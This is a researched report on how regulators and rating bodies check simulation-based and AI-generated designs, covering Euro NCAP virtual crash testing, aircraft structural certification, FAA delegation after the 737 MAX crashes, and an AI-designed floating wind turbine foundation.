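All of this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the maker keeps up to date for as long as it uses the tools. The maker must store every version of the tools that produced certification data and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. If a simulation has random elements, the maker must be able to repeat a run exactly. The authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has written technical guidance on the process.

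The regulation sets no general threshold for how closely a simulation must match reality. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the tolerance, and justifies them. That's reasonable, because a single number would hardly suit both a camera model and a brake model. But the authority then has to judge each justification, so it needs people who understand simulation about as well as the manufacturer's engineers do.

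The maker must choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the tools will perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside that set. This requirement seems impossible to meet in full, because no finite number of comparisons can guarantee it. The surrogate models for glider wings and thrombin inhibitors were accurate near their data but poor further away.

### The status of the UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted global rules for automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reports that such a system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that makers must support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, countries adopted identical rules in two votes, each under a different agreement. The first was for a regulation under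 the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties. The second was for a global technical regulation under an agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, none of which is party to the 1958 agreement.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the global technical regulation took about ten years to finalise. Both sets of rules rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the 1958 agreement, while under the other agreement each country designates an assessor to review it.

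The regulation under the 1958 agreement, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the parties have six months to object, although UN News had expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month. It takes effect at the end of the six months unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The secretary of the working party that drafted the rules told AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027. The EU can then use it in type approval, since EU law incorporates UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026).

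While the text was still in draft, two documents addressed how an assessor should check a maker's evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE, an engineers' association, to let the assessor point out situations that the maker had not tested and ask for evidence on them. In a note also on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission explains that the assessor's confirmatory tests may be virtual if they stay within what the tools can do. Such tests could reveal a bad driving decision but not an error in the tools, because the same error would affect the confirmatory tests.

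### A general text on virtual testing

So far, each regulation has had to permit simulation separately. In November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025), France proposed adding a common guideline on virtual testing for approval to a UN resolution on vehicle construction. A common text could cover ordinary parts as well as driving systems, so it would matter more for AI-designed structures than the automated-driving rules do.

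Up to 55 people from authorities and industry discussed the idea at a workshop on 7 May 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that a majority wanted to base the text on the automated-driving regulation rather than the emergency-braking one. They also preferred to put it in a different resolution, M.R.1, which covers both UN agreements. Virtual testing would remain an alternative that no manufacturer has to use. The group still had to agree on definitions, how to apply the text to components, levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins, and the skills auditors need.

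A further workshop was due on 25 September. GlobalAutoRegs reports that by November the United Kingdom and the European Commission had a joint proposal based on Regulation 185, and OICA, the international carmakers' association, had put forward a "multi-layer approach". The open issues were much the same as in May: definitions, credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, and the qualifications of authorities and technical services. Participants suggested another workshop in January and a small working group.

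Qualifications may be the hardest issue, because a common text can't create experts. If makers replace track tests with simulations, the technical services will need less track time and more people who can find flaws in a thousand-page simulation handbook. Makers can also hire these people. There seem to be no public figures on how many of them the technical services employ.

### How Euro NCAP checks a crash simulation

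Frontal crash simulation plays a larger role in consumer ratings than in regulation. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, crashes new cars and awards them up to five stars. It cannot keep a car off the market, but buyers pay attention to the stars, so makers have a strong incentive to take part and to make their simulations look good.

Euro NCAP used simulation in pedestrian ratings as early as 2009, mainly to set up physical tests. It formed a working group on simulated crashes in 2019. In 2024 it began collecting simulations of far-side impacts, in which the car is struck on the side away from the occupant, but at first the results did not affect a car's score. The current procedure, in Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), applies from January 2026.

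It compares simulations with sled tests. Technicians mount a car body with its front seats, belts and airbags on a sled, put dummies in the seats, and accelerate the sled so that the dummies experience the forces of a crash. The body doesn't crumple, so they can reuse it.

The maker starts with a computer model of the dummy that has already passed separate tests against the physical dummy, and combines it with its own calibrated model of the car. After that, the materials, airbags, contact settings and version of the simulation software must stay the same in every run. Only the details that define each crash may vary, such as the speed, the dummy's position and the moment when the airbag fires.

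The maker then simulates all the required crashes and uploads the results at least two weeks before the sled tests. Euro NCAP's server checks the data for signs of numerical problems. For example, the elements of a crash model can distort in ways that absorb no real energy, an artefact called hourglassing, and the energy the software uses to suppress it must stay below 10% of the model's maximum internal energy. The simulated dummy's hip must also move less than 10 mm up or down in the first 5 milliseconds, because a larger movement would mean the dummy was not seated properly. These checks assume a conventional simulation, and a neural surrogate has no hourglass energy.

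Once the simulation results are complete, Euro NCAP issues a reference number. A laboratory then repeats two of the simulated crashes on a sled, with the number attached to the sled and visible in every video. The maker has already committed to its predictions, so it can't adjust them to match the measurements.

### Two measures of agreement

The comparison uses an international standard, ISO/TS 18571, which scores how closely two curves match over time on a scale from 0 to 1. A sensor in the dummy's head measures acceleration in three directions, so Euro NCAP combines three scores into one:

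*S* = *w*ₓ*S*ₓ + *w*ᵧ*S*ᵧ + *w*𝓏*S*𝓏

Each weight *w* is the peak reading in that direction during the physical test, divided by the sum of the three peaks. Suppose the peaks are 40 g forwards, 5 g sideways and 15 g vertically, and the scores are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. The combined score is about 0.71, and the poor sideways match has little effect because the sideways peak is small. The combined score must exceed 0.5 for each of the main sensors in the head, chest and pelvis, and for the sled and the shoulder belt.

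The second measure compares injury readings from the physical test and the simulation. Euro NCAP divides each reading by its limit. If the physical reading is at least half the limit, the two ratios must differ by less than 30 percentage points.

These tolerances are loose. The 2014 edition of the ISO standard classed any score up to 0.58 as poor. Under the injury rule, a simulation can pass if it predicts 45% of the injury limit when the real dummy reaches 70%. If the model makes the same 25-point error in a crash that nobody repeats on a sled, an injury reading at the limit could appear as 75% of it. However, Euro NCAP has to set tolerances that makers can meet, and even two physical tests of the same crash don't match perfectly.

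If a simulation fails, the maker has to show that the laboratory's conditions differed from those in the model. Euro NCAP may then let the maker simulate the two crashes again, using the actual positions of the dummy, seat and belt and the sled's actual acceleration. The maker cannot change the model. If the second comparison succeeds, the originally submitted results for the other crashes count towards the rating.

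Euro NCAP judges the maker's model by its predictions, so it never needs access to the model itself. This protects trade secrets and spares Euro NCAP's staff from reviewing millions of elements. But Euro NCAP has to trust that the maker used the same model in every run, including those without a sled test.

### What the frontal pilots found

*Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts* (Klug, Ressi and colleagues, 2026) reports two pilots of the procedure, one with a small petrol or diesel SUV and one with a larger electric SUV. The pilots used three dummies, representing a small woman, an average man and a large man, at speeds corresponding to crashes at 35, 50 and 56 km/h. The procedure calls for sled tests of only two of the five crashes, but laboratories tested all five in the pilots.

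| Speed | Driver | Passenger | Role in the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Average man | Large man | Sled test and simulation |
| 56 km/h | Large man | Small woman | Sled test and simulation |
| 35 km/h | Average man | Small woman | Simulation only |
| 35 km/h | Small woman | Average man | Simulation only |
| 56 km/h | Small woman | Large man | Simulation only |

Accelerometer scores were above 0.6 in every crash, except those for the passenger's head and chest in the first pilot, which were above 0.5. The models did about equally well in all five crashes, so two sled tests seem a fair guide to the other three, at least for these two cars. The largest errors in the head injury readings came at 56 km/h. In the first pilot, they came from the crash with the small female dummy in the driver's seat, which the normal procedure would only simulate.

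The simulations failed to reproduce the measurements from the lower legs. The knee-slide sensor reached a score of 0.5 in only two configurations across both pilots, and shin scores were generally low. In the first pilot, the simulations greatly overestimated the load on the lower shin. In the second, only one such load exceeded half the limit, and the simulation greatly underestimated it. A simple correction factor would therefore not help. Leg results were also poor in three further pilots in China, run by the research centre CATARC, even though those simulations used the measured acceleration of the sled, which made prediction easier.

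Part of the problem is that the physical tests vary. When laboratories repeated the 56 km/h crash with the large male dummy, one reading for the driver's right lower shin exceeded half the limit and the others did not. Small differences in how a foot or knee strikes the car may change the result greatly. Errors in the dummy and legroom models probably also contribute, and Klug and colleagues could not separate the three causes. Euro NCAP has excluded the lower legs from virtual assessment for now. This seems right, because makers' scores from these simulations would depend partly on luck.

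The physical tests differed from the simulations in other ways. The seat belt lay further out on the small female dummy than in the computer model, and the laboratory could not reproduce the modelled position. In one car, the steering column collapsed by a very different amount on the sled than in the simulation, for no obvious reason.

The pilots are good evidence that the procedure can work, but they covered few vehicles. The associations of European carmakers and suppliers helped pay for them, and two of the paper's authors work for carmakers. Still, the team reported the poor results for the legs in detail, and the results of the Chinese pilots were consistent with those of the European ones.

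Because the body doesn't crumple in a sled test, the test also can't check how an AI-designed structure would fold in a crash. It covers belts, airbags and seats, and the front of the car affects the result only through the acceleration pattern applied to the sled. In the pilots, the carmakers supplied that pattern from their own simulations. If a carmaker used a generative tool to design the front rails and its simulation got their folding wrong, the sled would reproduce the mistake and the dummy measurements would match the prediction. Only a crash test of a whole car would show the error.

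### Why Euro NCAP will choose the tests at random

In the first phase of the frontal procedure, makers know which two crashes the laboratory will repeat. A maker can run the same sled tests privately, tune its model to match them, then freeze the model and submit its predictions. The predictions would match the official tests well, but those tests would not show whether the model was accurate in the other three crashes. This could happen without dishonesty, because engineers tend to spend their time on the cases that someone will check.

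Klug and colleagues give this as a reason to draw the validation cases at random. Euro NCAP planned to do so for far-side impacts by 2026, and the researchers expect frontal impacts to follow by about 2029, once there is more experience with the procedure. The delay is understandable because a manufacturer that fails a random test needs to know whether its model or the test was at fault, which is not yet always clear for frontal crashes.

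Suppose a simulation model is wrong in one of five crashes. If the maker knows the two test cases, it can make sure the bad one isn't among them. If Euro NCAP instead picks two of the five at random after the maker has submitted its results, the chance of finding the error is 40%. If the model is wrong in two of the five, the chance is 70%. A maker that took the 40% risk with each of ten different cars would have a chance of more than 99% of being caught at least once.

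Random tests work here mostly as a deterrent. The maker can't tell which crashes will be drawn, so the easiest way to pass is to build a model that is right in all of them. If Euro NCAP announced the draw before the maker submitted its results, the maker could tune the model to the chosen cases as before. Two clean results are weak statistical proof. By the formula for sampling an automated gate, they show with 95% confidence only that the model would pass in at least 22% of possible crashes.

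This depends on being able to repeat any simulated crash in a laboratory, but Euro NCAP is already planning to use simulations that can't be repeated there. It hopes to include human body models in its ratings by 2029. These models represent bones, organs and soft tissue, and should predict injuries better than a model of a dummy does. Nobody can put a living person through a sled test to check the results, so Euro NCAP will have to rely on qualifying each human model in advance and tracing every version to prove that the maker did not alter it between runs.

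## Aircraft structures and the delegation of checking to the manufacturer

An aircraft maker can check its calculations by bending a real wing until it breaks. Such a test uses up a full-size airframe, so makers usually build only one for it and apply a few of the thousands of load cases the aircraft may meet. They calculate the rest, and as with crash simulations, regulators trust the calculations only after someone has compared them with physical tests. Regulators also have too few engineers to read all the calculations, so they leave much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees.

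### From metal samples to a whole aircraft

Engineers design for two loads. Limit load is the highest load they expect in service. Ultimate load is normally 1.5 times as high. To show by calculation that a part would survive it, they work out the highest stress in the part at that load, σ, and compare it with the stress that the material can bear, *F*:

margin of safety = *F*/σ − 1

If *F* is 840 megapascals and σ is 700, the margin is 0.2, so σ could rise by 20% before reaching *F*. A negative margin means the part fails the check. The margin is only as accurate as *F*, which comes from tests on samples, and σ, which comes from a simulation.

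Engineers check both numbers in a series of tests called the test pyramid, with many small, cheap tests at the bottom and a few large ones at the top. The table follows AIA's *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025), in which the US Aerospace Industries Association applies the pyramid to 3D-printed metal. (AM stands for additive manufacturing, the industry's term for 3D printing.)

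| Level | What engineers test | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Microstructure | Slices of metal under a microscope | Which printer settings cause pores or weak grains |
| Coupons | Small standard bars | The material's strength and how much it varies |
| Design elements | Features such as joints, holes and thin walls | How shape and surface change the strength |
| Parts | A complete bracket | Whether it fails where and when the model predicts |
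| Sub-assemblies and components | A wing section, then a wing | How parts share the load |
| Full aircraft | Static tests and flight tests | Whether the whole structure behaves as predicted |

Engineers use the results from one level of testing in the calculations for the next. If a prediction is wrong, they correct the model before using it on something larger. The AIA recommends testing one level above the part, and notes that a completed test pyramid reduces the testing that later designs need.

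US rules allow analysis in place of a strength test only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure, so a good record with machined aluminium brackets is weak evidence that the method will work for a branching titanium one. Even experienced companies can misjudge the strength of familiar structures. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke in a static test at 1.45 times limit load, about 3% short of the requirement, and Airbus had to strengthen it.

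### A printed bracket on the A350

Liebherr-Aerospace makes a small 3D-printed titanium bracket for the nose landing gear of the Airbus A350. The bracket holds a steel target that a sensor uses to detect whether the gear is down and locked. EASA's *Supplemental Document to Certification Memorandum Additive Manufacturing* (2025) describes how Liebherr qualified the bracket.

The company first fixed its specifications for the titanium powder, the printing process and the treatment afterwards. It then tested a few hundred samples for strength, fatigue, porosity and chemistry, and used the results in a computer model of the bracket under load. It also cut one of the first brackets at two places of different thickness and compared the metal. In production, it prints test bars alongside every batch and pulls them apart, and it inspects the brackets with X-rays and with a fluorescent dye that seeps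 into surface cracks.

EASA does not describe the bracket as optimised. If an engineer ran topology optimisation on it to save weight, the software might return a hollow, branching shape with thin walls. Much of Liebherr's evidence might then no longer apply, even though the function, metal and printer would be the same.

A machined part starts as a block of metal with known properties, but a printer forms the metal and the shape together. The metal's strength can depend on the direction of printing, the part's position in the machine, how often the powder has been reused and how quickly each region cooled. A thin branch cools differently from a thick test bar. If the design value of 840 megapascals came from thick bars and the branch is 20% weaker, the margin of 0.2 becomes −0.04. The AIA warns that even samples cut from a finished part may miss these local differences.

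Thin walls also make ordinary flaws more dangerous. A pore 0.2 mm across takes up 2% of the thickness of a 10 mm wall but 20% of a 1 mm wall, and X-rays may not reveal it inside a complicated shape. Fatigue cracks often start on rough surfaces, and nobody can polish or machine a surface that a tool cannot reach. EASA singles out "mathematically optimised structures" that rely on hidden or uninspectable internal features for particular attention.

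Inspectors only need to find pores larger than those in the bars used to test the material. If the bars contained pores of up to 0.2 mm, for example, their strength already reflects pores of that size. If inspectors can't detect larger pores, the AIA says the applicant must show that the process is unlikely to produce them, and it recommends against relying on this approach for critical parts.

Optimisation creates a further problem even when the simulation is accurate. It removes spare metal, as with the car seat bracket, so an optimised bracket may have twenty spots with a margin near zero where a conventional one has a single spot. For a part whose failure would be serious, engineers commonly design to a strength that at least 99% of the material should exceed. If strength varied independently from spot to spot, the chance of at least one such spot falling below that strength would be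 up to 1% for the conventional bracket and up to 18% for the optimised one. The true difference is probably smaller, because spots in the same print tend to be weak or strong together, and a weak spot breaks only under a high enough load. Still, the same calculated margin gives less protection in the optimised bracket. EASA adds that optimisation can change how a part fails, so that a bracket once limited by its strength under a single heavy load might instead crack after years of vibration.

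Some parts can't be inspected. For a heat exchanger with a lattice inside, the AIA suggests a pressure test well above normal operating pressure. If an applicant has not measured how much the material varies, EASA's draft allows acceptance tests on parts throughout production. However, a single overload is a poor test of fatigue, and it has to include loading in the direction in which the part is weak.

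An engineer can avoid some of these problems by giving the optimiser a minimum wall thickness, a fixed printing direction and a rule that inspectors must be able to reach every surface. The bracket would be heavier but would need less new evidence.

### What it takes to qualify a part

The examples in EASA's supplement show how many specimens qualification requires. All are early uses of 3D printing in parts whose failure would matter little or not at all.

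| Part | Material samples | Tests on real parts |
|---|---|---|
| Hinges and fittings for an engine access panel (GKN) | 300, from 10 batches | 10 broken, plus tests of each assembly |
| Link for an engine's anti-ice ring (Lufthansa Technik) | More than 350, from 10 builds | 3 pulled apart, 9 cut up |
| Inserts for cooling air in a helicopter engine (Safran) | 152 strength results and 52 fatigue results | Rig and engine tests |

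The numbers are so large because it takes 299 random samples to be 95% confident that at least 99% of the material is stronger than the weakest sample. Engineers who know how the strength is distributed need fewer samples, but they also have to cover several printing directions, powder batches and kinds of load.

Approval for most of these parts applies to one printer, identified by its serial number. If a company adds a second machine, the AIA wants that machine to go through the full performance qualification, although the company can reuse the first machine's procedures. Changing a key setting also means requalifying.

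These costs would make it impractical to qualify thousands of AI-generated brackets one at a time. Companies can instead group parts with the same material, process and important features into a part family that shares one set of strength data. Once a company has paid for the first few hundred samples, the next bracket in the family may need only a calculation and a few confirming tests. Industry has not yet standardised how similar the parts must be. AIA cautions that small samples can hide real differences between designs, and an optimiser is likely to produce designs near the edge of a family, where similarity is hardest to judge.

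Companies also limit the damage from faults their tests miss. Only one of the three sensor brackets on the A350's landing gear is printed, while the other two are machined. Lufthansa Technik may replace at most four of the nine anti-ice links on an engine with printed ones until experience shows that these do not wear unusually. Mixing printed and conventional parts is a good defence against a fault shared by all printed parts. For the most critical parts, EASA says regulators are unlikely at first to accept a backup that is also printed.

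### How EASA decides what to examine

EASA's certification memorandum *Additive Manufacturing* (CM-S-008, 2025) ties the effort expected of an applicant to a part's novelty, complexity and criticality (how much the part matters to safety). An accompanying draft table for large aeroplanes uses four classes.

| Class | Worst effect of failure | Evidence of static strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of safe flight, or serious injury | Full |
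| B | Indirect effect on safe flight, or minor injury | Full |
| C | Slightly reduced function or slightly more work for the crew | Simplified |
| D | None | Little or none |

The memorandum's current policy covers only classes C and D. EASA wants companies to gain experience with parts in these classes before they print more critical ones, and it expects that enough data for classes A and B will be hard to collect in the near future.

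EASA allocates its own time in a similar way. Under the EU's airworthiness rules, it divides a project into groups of compliance evidence and sets a "level of involvement" for each. It first estimates how likely the company is to have missed a breach, based on the novelty and complexity of the work and the company's record. It then considers how serious a missed breach would be. In the lowest risk class, EASA does not check the company's compliance work for that group, and in the highest it reviews much of the data and may attend tests. EASA expects to be more involved than usual when a company starts 3D-printing parts.

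This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, but if the classification is wrong, someone else is less likely to catch the mistake. The applicant proposes the class, and a bracket in class D may get no strength test. EASA therefore asks for a conservative classification and reserves the right to demand the evidence behind it.

The company's record is also less informative when its methods change, for instance from drawing brackets by hand to optimising them. EASA can treat the new method as a novelty if it knows about the change.

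### Company employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has long delegated some of its checking by authorising people outside the agency to find that a design complies with the rules. A 2005 rule allowed it to authorise whole organisations as well. The manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who make findings for the FAA under the agency's supervision. The FAA can choose to make any finding itself, and is supposed to do so where the risk is high.

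The main argument for delegating checks to manufacturers is that the FAA lacks the capacity to do them all itself. The agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Even with delegation, certifying one new version of the Boeing 737 had taken five years and 110,000 hours of FAA staff time. Company engineers also know their aircraft better than an outside reviewer could.

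Employees who make findings for the FAA are in an awkward position because the manufacturer pays them and decides on their promotions. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure.

When a regulator delegates checking to a manufacturer, it relies on employees to report findings that could delay their own employer's product, whereas an independent engineer checking a building at least works for a different firm from the designer.

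### What the FAA did not see in the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The cause was flight-control software called MCAS, not a structural failure. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high. In both crashes the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it.

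Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when g-forces were also high. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, so a single faulty sensor could now trigger a much stronger movement.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents that described this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had also presented MCAS as an extension of an existing system, which made it look less novel. By November 2016, according to the inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

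Boeing also misclassified the risk. It rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. This rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. A House committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

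An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Because MCAS looked familiar and fairly harmless, the FAA had little reason to examine it closely, so it did not learn that MCAS had become more dangerous.

The FAA needed a rule that required a new risk rating after any large change in a system's power. MCAS became four times as strong without the certification engineers hearing of it. Keeping all the work at the FAA might not have been enough, because an FAA engineer who reviewed the original description in detail would still have read 0.6 degrees. Printed parts have an equivalent rule, which requires requalification after a change to a key printer setting.

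Delegation still made the failure more likely, because people with authority to act for the FAA had information the agency lacked, and their employer had reasons not to volunteer it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

The 737 MAX is a single case, so it can't show how often delegated findings are wrong. US airlines had an excellent safety record during decades of delegation. But most of the findings delegated in that period concerned familiar technology, so the record is weaker evidence for designs produced by a new method. It also reflects only errors serious enough to cause an accident.

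In-service monitoring did not make up for the missed error. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a crew command, and how that system can fail. The FAA must also approve each company employee who will make findings on its behalf. Those employees may talk to the agency directly, and managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Before the FAA delegates a finding about a critical design feature, it must review the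 assumptions about how pilots will react.

Two rules followed in 2024. One requires aircraft manufacturers to run a formal safety management system for finding and reducing hazards. The other tightens the safety assessment of aircraft systems, especially for hidden faults that leave an aircraft one more failure away from disaster.

The disclosure duty deals most directly with what went wrong, but it is written for systems that control the aircraft, not for parts like a printed bracket with an unusual internal shape. If a company classes the bracket as low-risk, the FAA may still learn little about it.

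The law made it easier for employees to report problems but did not remove their employer's power over their careers. An expert panel requested by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. These certificates cover individual aircraft, not designs, but the arrangement lets the FAA compare Boeing's checks with its own. If Boeing's employees consistently find fewer faults than FAA inspectors do in similar aircraft, Boeing's checks may be weaker.

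### The FAA's proposal of June 2026

Some reviews take time because the rules don't fit the design. The FAA may grant an exemption from a rule, write a special condition for a feature the rules don't cover, or find that the design offers an equivalent level of safety without following a rule's exact wording. Each requires extra data from the applicant and analysis by the agency.

In June 2026 the FAA proposed adding the exemptions and special conditions it issues most often to Part 25, its standards for large aeroplanes. It expects this to save time and money for both industry and the agency without reducing safety. It also wants to match more European requirements, which could help Boeing, Airbus, Embraer and Bombardier, according to *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* (Shepardson, 2026).

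The FAA's proposed Part 25 updates are mostly unrelated to structural strength. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) lists emergency exits, cabin layouts, fire protection in lavatories, medical stretchers, and controls for propellers and reverse thrust. *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), from the business aviation association NATA, describes new provisions for private aircraft and those with few passengers.

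The proposal could still help indirectly with unusual structures if it frees FAA engineers from settling the same cabin question repeatedly and they spend that time on new structures. That depends on whether the agency keeps those engineers and whether they have the right skills, since an expert on cabin exits may not be able to judge a printed titanium part. The proposal would not directly help with a feature the FAA has never seen, because there is no past decision to write into the rules.

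The FAA extended its original comment deadline of 25 August. Political pressure for speed has continued. In October, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had called for quicker approvals, citing long timelines and international competition.

### JetZero's million designs

JetZero, an American start-up, is using AI to design a blended wing body, a type of aircraft that no airline has flown. The wing and fuselage merge into one broad shape, so a change to either affects the other. An article by Graham Warwick, reprinted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *BWB and AI*, describes the company's work with Nvidia, a chip maker, and nTop, which makes geometric modelling software.

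At JetZero, AI agents choose design parameters, send the geometry to cloud computers and pass the results to aerodynamic analysis. One engineer can set up dozens of configurations to run overnight. Chief executive Tom O'Leary says the company is "running a million conceptual designs" and can get performance data in days instead of months. The agents follow design rules from Norm Princen, formerly Boeing's chief engineer for blended wing bodies. The rules bring decades of experience into the search, but an error in one could affect every design the agents produce.

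Almost none of this work needs to reach the FAA. JetZero has already frozen the design of its demonstrator and is using these studies for a later airliner and military tanker. Bradley Rothenberg, nTop's chief executive, says the software works up to the level of detail of a preliminary design review, after which engineers can continue with traditional tools. JetZero would then submit one airliner for certification.

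The shape is likely to cause more difficulty than the AI. A conventional fuselage is roughly a cylinder, so cabin pressure mainly stretches its skin. In a wide, flattened cabin, the pressure also tends to bend the walls outwards. The FAA has little experience to help it judge calculations for a large airliner of this kind, so JetZero will probably need extensive tests at most levels of the pyramid, along with special conditions for features that Part 25 does not cover.

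O'Leary wants to use the faster tools to incorporate airlines' requests into the design between twice-yearly meetings with them. That should be valuable while the aircraft exists only on a computer. But once JetZero starts testing structures until they break, a change to the aircraft's shape could force it to repeat some of those tests.

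## A wind turbine foundation designed by AI and reviewed by a classification society

The China Classification Society has given Approval in Principle to a foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine that Yu and colleagues designed with AI, whereas JetZero has yet to submit an aircraft from its search to a regulator. The team, led from Zhejiang University, calls its design system The AI Engineer. The researchers conclude that the approval proves that the system's automated screening gate is a "faithful predictor" of professional judgement. If so, a developer could explore thousands of foundations and rely on the gate to identify those that a society would accept. The way the gate scores designs gives several reasons to doubt that conclusion.

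### From requirements to a steel structure

The foundation is a semi-submersible, a group of hollow steel columns that floats partly below the surface while mooring lines hold it in place. A language model first turns the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the society's rules into a structured specification. The system then takes an existing design, such as OC4, a public research model for a 5 MW turbine, and marks out the space where software may add or remove material. Topology optimisation finds a layout within that space.

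To adapt the layout to a larger turbine, the system keeps the vertical dimensions and multiplies the horizontal ones by

*s* = *x*√(*P*₁/*P*₀)

where *P*₀ is the power of the original turbine and *P*₁ that of the new one. Going from 5 to 20 MW, the square root is 2, so the columns start out twice as wide and twice as far apart. The correction *x* comes from a small optimisation that looks for the least steel per megawatt without letting the platform lean more than 5° under the turbine's rated thrust.

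Particle swarm optimisation then adjusts the diameter and wall thickness of each member to make the structure as light as possible within these limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Average tilt in operation | 5° |
| Maximum tilt in operation | 10° |
| Load on a member divided by its allowable load | 1.0 |
| Natural frequency | Clear of the rotor's turning frequency and of three times that frequency |
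| Fatigue damage at welds over 25 years | One third of the damage calculated to cause failure |

The search runs for up to 100 generations. Simulating every candidate in full would take too long, so the swarm evaluates them with a quick linear calculation. A slower program, Zwind, then simulates wind, waves, structure and turbine controls together, in normal operation and in extreme seas.

When a step fails, the system chooses from a predefined set of corrections. For example, if resizing the members can't bring a design within its limits, it goes back and changes the design space. When a solver can't reach a solution, the system may apply the load in smaller steps, or relax the solver's tolerance and accept a less exact answer. Human engineers do this too, but they normally know when they have done it. A reviewer should check whether any result in the submission came from a run with a relaxed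 tolerance, because an automatic fix could turn a failure into a false pass.

### The comparison with TuQiang

Yu and colleagues compare their foundation with TuQiang, a 20 MW floating demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years.

| | AI-generated design | TuQiang |
|---|---|---|
| Steel per megawatt | 255.5 tonnes | 278 tonnes |
| Total steel at 20 MW | 5,110 tonnes | 5,560 tonnes |
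| Capital cost per kilowatt | ¥18,197 | ¥19,800 |

Steel and cost both fall by 8.1%, probably because the cost was calculated from the amount of steel. Multiplying TuQiang's cost by the ratio of the two steel figures gives exactly the reduced cost, ¥18,197. The cost figures imply a saving of about ¥71,000 per tonne of steel avoided, several times the normal cost of fabricated steelwork. A lighter hull doesn't make the turbine or the power cable cheaper, so the true saving is probably well below 8.1%.

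The steel saving is more believable. In simulation, the new platform moved about as much as or less than TuQiang in extreme seas, and stayed within its strength and fatigue limits. But designs often gain weight as engineers add stiffeners and local reinforcement, so a fair comparison would use TuQiang's weight at the same early stage.

TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation are among the paper's authors, and representatives of the project's owner supplied the site data. Their involvement means that the baseline figures are likely to be accurate, and that the people who set up the system already knew what a good foundation for this site looked like. They estimate that the set-up took about three person-months. This is not comparable with the two years spent on TuQiang, because the consortium had to develop a demonstration unit and not only a concept.

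### What the Automated Reviewer measures

Yu and colleagues use a formula called the Automated Reviewer to decide which concepts deserve further work, a decision companies have always made through internal reviews. The formula scores each candidate from 0 to 100 on five dimensions and takes a weighted average. The system stops searching when a candidate averages at least 85 with no score below 60.

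The weights below are the real ones, while the two designs are invented to show their effect.

| Dimension | Weight | Light design | Durable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.15 | 100 | 100 |
| Steel per megawatt | 0.30 | 100 | 60 |
| Unit cost | 0.25 | 100 | 60 |
| Constructability | 0.15 | 60 | 100 |
| Fatigue life | 0.15 | 60 | 100 |
| **Weighted average** | | **88** | **78** |

The light design passes with the lowest permitted scores for fatigue life and ease of construction, while the durable one fails because it is heavy and expensive. A classification society would have no reason to prefer the light one, since excess steel is the owner's concern. *Risk Engineering Guidelines for the Insurance of Floating Offshore Wind Farms* (Stevens, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of classification as verifying the strength and integrity of the floater and the reliability of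 the equipment on it. Stability and moorings, which a society does examine, have no score.

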